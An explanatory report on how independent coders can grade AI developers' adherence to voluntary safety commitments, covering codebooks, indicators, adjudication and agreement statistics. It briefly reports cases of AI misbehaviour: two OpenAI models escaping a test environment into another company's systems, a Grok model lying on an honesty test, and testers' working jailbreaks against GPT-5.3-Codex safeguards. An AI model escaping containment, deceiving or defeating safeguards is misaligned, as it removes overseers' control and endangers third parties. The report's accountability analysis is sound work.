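# Grading AI Developers' Adherence to Voluntary Safety Commitments with Independent Coders

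## Voluntary commitments and what a grade of adherence measures

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to do something for safety, or to refrain from something, when no law requires it. Governments have sought many such commitments since 2023. The White House obtained one from fifteen companies that year, the G7 and Canada issued codes of conduct, and a summit in Seoul produced further commitments in 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance.

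Voluntary promises let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal, and they are easier to apply across borders than statutes, but there is no penalty for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that a company can sign, do only part of what it promised or none of it, and still appear to have taken significant action. Outsiders can grade companies to see which ones kept their word. They settle on the exact text of the promise, break it into narrow questions and collect evidence on each company. Two people then answer the questions separately, and a third resolves any disagreements.

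### The main promises

The Biden administration secured its commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. On product safety, they promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. On security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model) and to reward outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The other four promises, on public trust, were to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made sound and images, report publicly on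 what models can and cannot do, study societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems like climate change and cancer detection.

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. A later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments. Wang and colleagues note, however, that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it.

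The scope of the commitments also changed between rounds. In July 2023 they covered generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under the new wording, a company some way behind the leaders would have had a good deal more to do for its next model than the little required under the July wording.

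Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at an AI summit held in Seoul by the British and South Korean governments. They included the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework, its own policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would use its framework to set the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial information so sensitive that the harm would outweigh the public benefit. The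 summit set up no inspectorate and no penalty, but anyone could check on the due date whether a company had published a framework.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another document at the White House. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) gives its title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and press reports differ in which name they use. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump published the document on Truth Social, his social network.

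The accord sets out four layers of control, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of the wording:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
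- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they bring to light.

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into possibly unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, but under existing law, not the accord.

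Some deadlines followed. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the White House's account of the meeting. By 31 December, the companies were to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and their board committees were to meet and review compliance.

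### Good, clear, kept

Arguments about these commitments tend to conflate three separate questions: whether keeping the promise would make people safer (quality), whether two careful readers would agree on what would break it (clarity), and whether the company kept it (adherence). A grade of adherence measures only whether the company kept its promise.

A grade of adherence measures whether a developer kept its promise, not how much the promise protects people. Suppose a developer promises to post a page on the known limitations of every new model on the day of release, and always does so. It has fully kept a clear promise, though the page does little to protect anyone. A competitor promises never to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, then releases a model after its own tests show that it gives such help. The competitor gets the lowest mark for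 adherence, even though its promise would have protected people far more if kept. If it had promised only to "take biological risks seriously", coders could not grade its adherence until somebody decided what those words require.

American law on foreign investment makes a similar distinction. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains that when the government committee that reviews such investment for security risks makes an agreement with a company to reduce those risks, the agreement must be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. The article's writer led a team at the committee. Effectiveness is a matter of quality, while verification and monitoring depend on clear wording and on someone being able to see the evidence.

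The essay argues that the accord does badly by that measure, because its signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and no fact about a company could show such a sentence to be false. The criticism of that sentence is fair, but in a later passage in The Tribune, the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A grader could reasonably treat the later sentence as the promise and the four layers as its content, or decline to do so. The grader should decide before looking at any company's conduct, since otherwise the verdict may influence the reading.

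The December dates made parts of the accord easier to grade. Coders can check whether a company has hired an external auditor by the end of the year. The board review is harder to grade because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and missed the date has arguably done what it said. Meeting these deadlines also doesn't show how well a company did the work. A signatory could show its auditor very little and still earn full marks for hiring one on time.

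A grade of adherence also cannot show whether a commitment changed what a company did. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that many developers already have internal safety teams. Such a company may keep part of its promise under the accord without changing anything. To judge the promise's effect, one would need to know what the company would have done had it never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that readers can judge this.

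### Why the standard must be fixed and external

The standard is the text against which a grader scores a developer. Scores can be compared between companies only if this text is the same for every company and does not change during grading.

A grader who held the July 2023 signatories of the White House commitments to the July scope and later signatories to the September scope would be scoring two different obligations under one name, and a gap between the groups might come from the wording alone. The accord raises a similar problem because the December 2026 dates come from a White House statement about a meeting, not from the document the executives signed. A grader has to state whether those dates are part of the standard and apply the same rule to all six companies.

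The standard should also be external, meaning that a body other than the developer issued it, so that no single company can set its own requirements. Companies may still have influenced an external standard, since governments usually consult them on such texts and the accord itself was a joint declaration. The accord is weaker on this point than it looks. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The minimum internal standards due in January 2027 partly support his objection, because if each company writes its own, six signatories could satisfy the same clause with different levels of care.

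A common text fits some companies badly. Several signatories of the White House commitments largely do not develop models, and Wang and colleagues doubt that it was appropriate to ask them for extra security around model weights. A company may also be graded against a text it did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six signatories of the 2026 accord. A grader may measure their conduct against that accord for comparison, but they would not be breaking a promise if they fell short.

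Companies' own safety frameworks are often far more specific than anything a government has persuaded them to sign, which makes the frameworks attractive to grade. Zhang and colleagues describe the core of these frameworks as a conditional promise, in which the developer says in advance how it will test for dangerous capabilities, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and which protections it will then put in place. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three frameworks and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the protections proved insufficient. Frameworks have also begun to acquire legal force in some places, such as California, where a law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

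An adherence score records whether a company did what it said it would do, so comparing two companies' scores does not show which is more careful. A developer with a lax framework can comply easily, while a stricter rival can fall short of a demanding one and score lower, although its models may be safer. If readers treat the scores as comparable, companies have a reason to promise less. METR notes that developers may update their policies as their understanding of the risks improves. This is sensible, but it also means that a company can avoid breaking a rule by deleting it first. A grader therefore has to name the version in force on the date of the conduct, and should report the deletion separately as a change in the quality of the commitment.

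### The working vocabulary

The people who assign the scores are called coders. The term comes from social science, where coding a document means sorting its contents into categories under set rules, and is unrelated to programming. A language model can also act as a coder.

Coders score each commitment by indicators, which are narrow criteria derived from it. For example, Wang and colleagues derived four indicators from the White House commitment on societal risks, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Coders could still disagree on this indicator, since one might accept a sentence in the terms of use and another might want evidence of a working filter. The codebook, a written set of rules for scoring each indicator, has to specify which is enough.

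Some evidence is too technical for a coder to judge alone. For example, few people can tell from a description of access controls whether model weights are safe from a determined thief. In such cases, a specialist can establish what the developer did and write a sourced account of it, called an expert report. The coders then score the developer by applying the codebook to the facts in the report.

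A score is reliable if different coders reach it from the same evidence. Reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because coders can agree while all measuring the wrong thing. A score is valid if it measures adherence, and the most likely problem here is that it measures openness instead. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they did. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories from the companies' own public documents, and the average score for the security of model weights was 17%. That figure may reflect poor security or a reasonable reluctance to disclose security measures, and agreement between coders cannot show which.

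Traceability means that a reader can follow every score back to a rule in the codebook, a source, and a named version of each document. This takes some effort because, as Wang and colleagues found, companies often withdraw documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. A grader who keeps only a link may have no evidence to show when a company disputes its score a year later.

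## Turning a vague promise into criteria

Once a grader has fixed the text of a commitment, somebody has to decide what would count as keeping it. Political scientists face the same problem when they score countries on democracy, a word with several competing meanings. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide the path from an idea to a score into four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people might give a term. The systematised concept is the one formulation a researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. Indicators are the scoring rules the researcher derives from that definition, and scores are the results of applying those rules to actual cases.

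Researchers can also move back up the levels, for instance by rewriting an indicator after it produces odd scores. Adcock and Collier judge a measure by whether its scores capture the systematised concept, and treat arguments about the background concept separately. This distinction helps when a company disputes its grade, because a complaint that coders misapplied the definition needs a different answer from a complaint that the definition is not what the company promised.

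### Splitting a Seoul clause

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the Seoul commitments. Under the second numbered commitment, companies will set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will assess whether a model has breached the thresholds and monitor how close it is to doing so. The rest of the clause uses "should": the thresholds should draw on input from trusted actors, align with relevant international agreements, and come with an explanation and specific examples.

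The background concept is broad enough that one reader might take the clause as a promise to think seriously about worst cases, and another as a promise to set a limit and never exceed it. A grader could systematise it as requiring that, by the February 2025 summit in France, the company had published a level of each severe risk that it would not accept, described well enough for someone else to recognise it, and had begun checking its models against that level. The clause then yields eight indicators, most of which two careful readers could apply differently.

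| Indicator | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publishes thresholds | A level for every severe risk the company names, beyond which it will stop | At least one level that triggers extra safeguards |
| 2. Assesses models against them | Published results for each frontier model | A statement that the company ran tests |
| 3. Monitors how close models are | Repeated measurements of the remaining distance | Some form of early warning |
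| 4. Makes a breach recognisable | A number or an observable event | A description that experts could apply |
| 5. Takes input from trusted actors | Named outsiders, including the home government | A statement that it consulted outsiders |
| 6. Aligns with international agreements | No workable test | No workable test |
| 7. Explains how it chose the thresholds | Reasons for each one | A general account of the method |
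| 8. Gives examples of intolerable risk | A scenario for each threshold | One illustration |

Coders can resolve some disagreements by reading the whole document. The clause refers to risks, but the policies that METR first studied all used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions linked to the summit in France, reports that several participants found it hard to translate between risk and capability thresholds. Coders do not need to do this, because the definitions at the end of the Seoul text allow companies to use either. Indicator 4 is based on the same definitions, under which it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

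The word "severe" is harder, since the text never defines it and published definitions of similar terms differ widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with California's law. An accident that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would meet only this last definition. A codebook can adopt each company's own definition, which rewards companies for setting a high threshold, or apply a single threshold that no company agreed to.

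"Adequately mitigated" leaves open how good the safeguards must be and who judges them. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but "sufficiently" is also undefined. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released in February 2026, describes a campaign in which hired testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a safeguard. They submitted 21 and found six that worked completely against one layer of the defences. OpenAI decided that these did not block the release, given its other layers, and judged the remaining risk sufficiently minimised. A lenient coder could accept that judgement, but a strict one would want OpenAI to have set in advance a success rate above which it would hold the model back.

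In the clause on outside input, "as appropriate" follows the mention of home governments. It may mean that a company must consult its government wherever feasible, or that it may decide for itself whether to consult at all. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, risk assessment incorporates feedback from outside experts and the American government "where appropriate." This satisfies indicator 5 under the lenient reading, but it fails under the strict reading because the sentence describes a general practice and leaves open whether anyone outside the company commented on these particular thresholds.

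Some readers take "should" as an obligation and others as advice. In its press release on the summit, the UK government wrote that companies "will take input from trusted actors", but the commitments themselves use "should". A grader who worked from the press release would hold companies to a stricter promise than they made.

### Design choices and their costs

An indicator can repeat the words of the commitment or interpret them. "Has the company adequately mitigated the risk?" is faithful to the text, but coders' answers will depend on their temperament. Coders will agree more on "Has the company published the results of outsiders' attempts to defeat its safeguards?", though a company could fairly reply that it never promised to publish such results. Printing the original words beside each interpreted question at least lets readers see what the grader added. Splitting a commitment into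 more indicators tends to make each question easier to answer, but it requires more work and more interpretation. Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators for the eight White House commitments, and graders of written safety frameworks have used as many as 65 criteria.

Yes/no scales are the easiest to apply consistently, but they give a company that met most of a commitment the same mark as one that ignored it. Graded scales record partial fulfilment but create more borderline cases. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues, which grades frameworks for quality rather than companies for adherence, has six grades from A to F. They concede that graders may struggle to tell the grades apart and that many of the criteria are difficult to measure objectively. For adherence, three levels (kept, partly kept, not kept) are probably enough, provided the codebook describes the middle one with an example so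 that coders don't use it whenever they are unsure.

Their rubric also gives every criterion equal weight, although they doubt that all matter equally. Weights can change which company ranks higher. Suppose company A meets only indicators 1 to 4 of the Seoul clause, while company B publishes thresholds too vague to test and meets indicators 5 to 8. With equal weights, B leads by 63% to 50%. If the three indicators that rest on "will" count double, A leads by 64% to 55%. Neither scheme is neutral, so a grader should choose one before scoring, explain the choice, and publish the score for each indicator so that others can apply their own weights.

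Many safety promises are conditional, like the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks stay above the thresholds. A company whose models have never come near a threshold has not yet had to act on that promise. Counting untriggered promises as kept inflates the score. For example, a company with ten indicators, four of them untriggered, that kept three of the other six would get 70% instead of 50%. It is better to mark the untriggered indicators "not triggered" and leave them out of the average.

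That rule creates its own problem, because the company usually decides whether the condition has occurred. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents findings from the watchdog group The Midas Project, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original version of Anthropic's safety framework. Karnofsky wrote that it created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A grader should therefore score separately whether the company tested for the condition and showed its results. If it did not, the right mark is "trigger undetermined".

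A promise may also not apply to a company or a product. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models trail well behind arguably has few obligations under the testing clauses. Coders should grant an exemption only if the standard's wording supports it. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. If the framework contained no exception for coding models, a strict coder would mark the promise broken and record xAI's explanation. Excluding the item as "not applicable" would let the company add an exception to its promise after the fact.

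xAI also shows why the cut-off date for evidence matters. Gallagher describes its framework of February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, as a draft consisting largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months later. Graders who stopped collecting evidence in March 2025 would have reached the opposite verdict from those who stopped in September on whether xAI had published thresholds. The solution is to score conduct on the due date and note late fulfilment separately. New signatories complicate this because they had less time before the deadline than the original sixteen. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that additional organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

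When a commitment's wording is ambiguous, a grader can score each indicator under both a strict and a lenient reading and publish the results side by side. The gap between the two scores shows how much the verdict depends on interpretation, and a company that fails under both readings cannot blame the wording. Scoring both readings roughly doubles the coders' work on the disputed items, and it lets a company advertise the higher score while its critics quote the lower one. The lenient reading also needs a limit, and a sensible one is to allow only interpretations that a careful person could reach without hearing the company's defence.

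Both readings should be in the codebook before scoring begins. Adcock and Collier expect researchers to refine indicators after seeing scores, which is harmless when the cases are countries in a data set. When the cases are a handful of well-known companies, a late change looks like an attempt to raise or lower a particular company's score. Graders can instead test and revise the codebook on superseded documents or on companies outside the sample, then freeze it. If they find a serious fault afterwards, they should publish the change and rescore every company under the new rule.

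### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened an experimental version of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's safety tests. It published one on 16 April. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was due once an experimental model became generally available. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google maintained that it was honouring them.

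The critics have a good point about purpose, since a safety report is most useful when people start using the model, and the Seoul text makes no exception for experimental versions. But the text sets no deadline for a report on any particular model, and the only date it gives is for publishing a safety framework. Signatories agree to assess risks before deployment, to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, and to report models' capabilities and limitations publicly.

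A codebook would score testing and publication separately. On testing before deployment, a lenient coder would accept Google's statement, while a strict coder would require evidence of when the tests took place. On publication, a strict coder who thinks the duty to report begins with public access would mark the safety report late. A lenient coder would mark the promise kept, because the report appeared within weeks and no deadline had passed. The claim that Google published its safety report after release therefore holds under both readings, but the claim that Google broke the Seoul commitments holds only under the strict one.

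Gallagher describes a later dispute over whether Google had a new duty to test. In its framework, Google promises evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, the company updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had carried out further ones. A jump of that size meets any ordinary sense of "material", so the update triggered the condition under both readings. It remains unclear what the additional evaluations consisted of.

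### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a precaution it took because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project then charged that OpenAI had not put in place the protections its framework required at this level against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The group argued that this also broke the California law requiring developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the protections were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

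The disputed passage is a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that such a model could get around its monitoring. A second table, on capabilities OpenAI is still researching, lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any tracked area.

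The layout favours The Midas Project's stricter reading, though OpenAI's is possible, since a safeguard presumably exists to meet the risk described beside it. On OpenAI's reading, High cybersecurity capability triggers the protections only when combined with autonomy, so the requirement in the first table would add little to the second. On the stricter reading, both tables have a purpose, because the second extends the protections to areas such as biology, where High capability alone doesn't trigger them.

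Close readers of the text disagreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote in a public post reported by Nolan that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical 2025 post about the new framework on the forum LessWrong, had already stated that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger these protections and called the framework unclear about the role of autonomy. Its writer was harsh about OpenAI throughout and had no release to defend, which is good evidence that the lenient reading was not invented to justify the release.

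Under the strict reading, OpenAI probably broke the promise. The company wrote in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment risks call for. A coder would still have to establish that the internal deployment was "large-scale", a condition that most accounts of the dispute leave out. OpenAI's description of a large monitoring system covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools suggests that it was.

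Under the lenient reading, the score depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of this, but acknowledged that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, an American government testing centre saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This falls short of the framework's definition, which requires a model to carry out something like an entire cyberattack without human direction, but it makes it hard to rule out long-range autonomy with confidence. The lenient score is therefore "trigger undetermined" rather than "kept".

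OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the card that accompanied the release, and promised to make it explicit in later versions of the framework. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. A codebook can address this objection by accepting a company's clarifications only if they predate the conduct. Otherwise, a company could win a dispute by explaining afterward what it had meant.

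In July 2026, two more capable OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They reportedly operated independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, argued that the protections were now required even under OpenAI's interpretation. His argument about the July models is strong, and coders should score it as a new item. It is irrelevant to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released five months earlier.

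The incident also raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston acknowledged that this phrase leaves room for dispute. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Because either ability is enough, a coder could use the second to settle the question without deciding what "all severity levels" means, though "novel" and "hardened" would each need a definition.

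### Unscorable clauses and the grader's own views

A clause is unscorable if coders could not say what would break it even with full access to the company. The sixth Seoul indicator is unscorable because, although governments have treaties on biological weapons, the commitments don't define what it means for a capability threshold to "align" with one, and mentioning the treaty would not make a threshold any more aligned. The GPT-5.3-Codex clause can be scored because coders could recognise success and failure under each reading. If a clause can be scored but the company withholds the evidence, coders should mark it "insufficient evidence", since disclosure could resolve it.

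Graders should publish the number of unscorable clauses next to the score. If they drop such clauses from the average without saying so, a company that makes ten vague promises and keeps one easy one can score 100%.

Turning a vague promise into criteria risks replacing the company's promise with the grader's. A grader who turns "severe" into a number of deaths has added something to the promise, and graders can also be drawn to what is easy to count. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some experts valued thresholds based on the computing power used in training because outsiders can verify them, but the experts widely agreed that such thresholds should not be used alone because computing power is an imperfect proxy for risk. Coders would agree almost perfectly on whether a company had set such a threshold, but their answer would reveal little about whether it had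 kept the Seoul clause.

Refusing to interpret a vague promise is also a choice, and it favours the companies that wrote most vaguely. Adcock and Collier describe the choice of a definition as real but limited, because established usage rules out most candidates. They advise researchers to defend their definition with specific arguments instead of claiming that the concept allows no other. For a safety promise, graders would tie each indicator to particular words in the text and explain why they read them that way. Graders can also send the codebook to the companies before scoring and invite them to propose a different reading. A company that proposes one commits itself to a meaning before it knows its score.

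## Double coding, the third coder and measures of agreement

After graders freeze the codebook, specialists gather the evidence and coders score it. The steps have to follow a fixed order because several of the checks stop working if a coder sees someone else's score too early.

### The procedure

An expert first writes a report on each company but should leave the scoring to the coders. If the report said that a company had "partly kept" its promise to test for biological risks, both coders would probably copy that verdict. The expert should also list what they looked for and did not find, because otherwise the coders can't tell whether a safeguard is missing or the expert didn't search carefully.

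The report should show how strong the evidence from each source is. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) coded how 26 insurance products and exclusions treat 55 AI-related threats. They sorted their evidence into insurers' own publications, regulatory filings and trade press, and never coded a threat as covered or excluded on the basis of a single press article. They accepted marketing pages, and warned that their results therefore describe what insurers claim to cover, which may differ from what insurers would pay. A grader who accepts a developer's blog post as proof of safety testing likewise measures the adherence that the developer claims.

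The coders then train on a pilot set of practice items from outside the sample. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, gave 32 coders a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%. All of them passed, with scores between 95% and 98%. The researchers keep the test files confidential, so outsiders cannot verify these figures or judge how hard the test was.

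A pilot can also expose a faulty rule. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper on language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, set a minimum of 0.7 for agreement beyond chance. On 30 practice conversations, agreement on one code fell below that minimum. The researchers then required coders to quote a passage to support the most favourable score, told them to choose the unfavourable score when the basis was ambiguous, and added a category for borderline cases. Agreement on that code rose to 0.74 for one language model and 0.72 for another. Part of the improvement came from deciding ambiguous cases in advance, which makes favourable scores rarer. Graders of AI companies can also use a default like this if they tell readers which way it shifts the scores.

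After the pilot, two coders score every item without seeing each other's marks. Akhtar (2026) describes a careful version of this in *Reflective Computing*, a study of 134 interactive systems such as apps and ambient displays. Akhtar was the first coder. The second received only the frozen codebook and a shuffled list of the systems, and gave a one-line reason and a confidence rating with every score. Shuffling would also help with AI companies. A coder who scores one company from start to finish may let a good first impression raise its scores on later indicators, and a coder whose standards loosen over several weeks will favour whichever company comes last. Hiding the companies' names is rarely practical, since a report on Claude or Gemini identifies its maker.

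The grader computes agreement before the coders talk to each other, because once they have settled their differences they agree on everything and the figure is meaningless. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports perfect agreement for fifteen of its free-text fields, but acknowledges that the text was entered by consensus. In the released data, the researchers also assumed that two coders had agreed wherever the disagreement log had no entry, so any unlogged dispute counts as agreement. Saving each coder's sheet before anyone compares them avoids the problem.

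The grader should next look for patterns in the disagreements. On one of Akhtar's measures, whether a system protects a person's idle moments, the coders agreed on only 46% of systems. In 44 of the 72 disagreements, Akhtar had given a 0 and the second coder a 1. Akhtar had given a 0 to any system that failed to protect idle time, while the written rule reserved 0 for systems that actively filled it. Akhtar clarified the rule in the second coder's favour before deciding any individual case. A similar split could arise when grading AI companies if one coder thought "publish" included sending a document to a regulator. Clarifying the rule would settle many items at once, but the grader would also need to rescore the items on which the coders had agreed.

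A third coder, the adjudicator, then decides the items on which the first two coders still disagree and writes down the reasons, citing the codebook and the evidence. Ideally, the adjudicator scores each item before seeing the first two scores and then reads the coders' reasons, because a score from a colleague they know may sway the decision. The last step is to release the scores and everything needed to check them.

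### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, pₒ:

pₒ = items given the same score by both coders ÷ all items scored by both

The agreement rate is easy to understand, but luck can push it up. Two coders who each wrote "kept" on nine items in ten at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For a yes/no question, it is the product of the two coders' rates of "yes" plus the product of their rates of "no". Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

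Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own distribution of scores, while alpha pools all the coders' scores. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of two coders who score ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six, so Dₒ is 0.4. Together they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s, so Dₑ is 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is hardly better than chance.

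Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing scores, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. This suits a scale of kept, partly kept and not kept, where a split between kept and not kept is more serious than a split between neighbouring scores. For one set of scores from four coders, Krippendorff obtains an alpha of 0.743 when every mismatch counts the same and 0.815 when the scores are treated as ranks, so graders should state which version they used.

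Both measures behave oddly when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose two coders judge whether companies met 100 indicators:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The agreement rate is 90%. Each coder said yes 95% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about −0.05, and alpha is about the same, so by both measures the coders agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

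*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) uses this table as a test case. In another of its test cases, both coders say yes on 85 items and no on 5, and they disagree on 10, five in each direction. The agreement rate is still 90%, but kappa is 0.44. Kappa would be 0.80 if the 90 agreed items were divided evenly between yes and no. Because kappa depends heavily on how many promises the companies broke, a grader cannot use it to compare coding quality between a standard that almost everyone keeps and one that half the companies break.

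Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* tested a checklist for scoring adherence to a hospital admission scheme. On one item, eight raters reached 97% agreement but a multi-rater kappa of only 0.027. On five others, they all gave the same answer every time, so kappa could not be calculated because there was no variation. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases. One answer could well exceed that share for easy promises, such as naming a contact for vulnerability reports.

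Gwet's AC1, one of the alternatives statisticians have proposed, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 for the table above, close to the raw agreement rate. That is too reassuring for grading adherence, because the two coders wrote "no" ten times between them but never about the same item. If the purpose is to find broken promises, the low kappa is a fair warning, since the coders have not shown that they can do this reliably. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe an older suggestion that shows the problem clearly: report agreement on yes and on no separately. Here 180 of the 190 yes marks had a match, and none of the 10 no marks did. Graders could publish the whole table next to the agreement rate and kappa or alpha, so that readers can work out any other measure.

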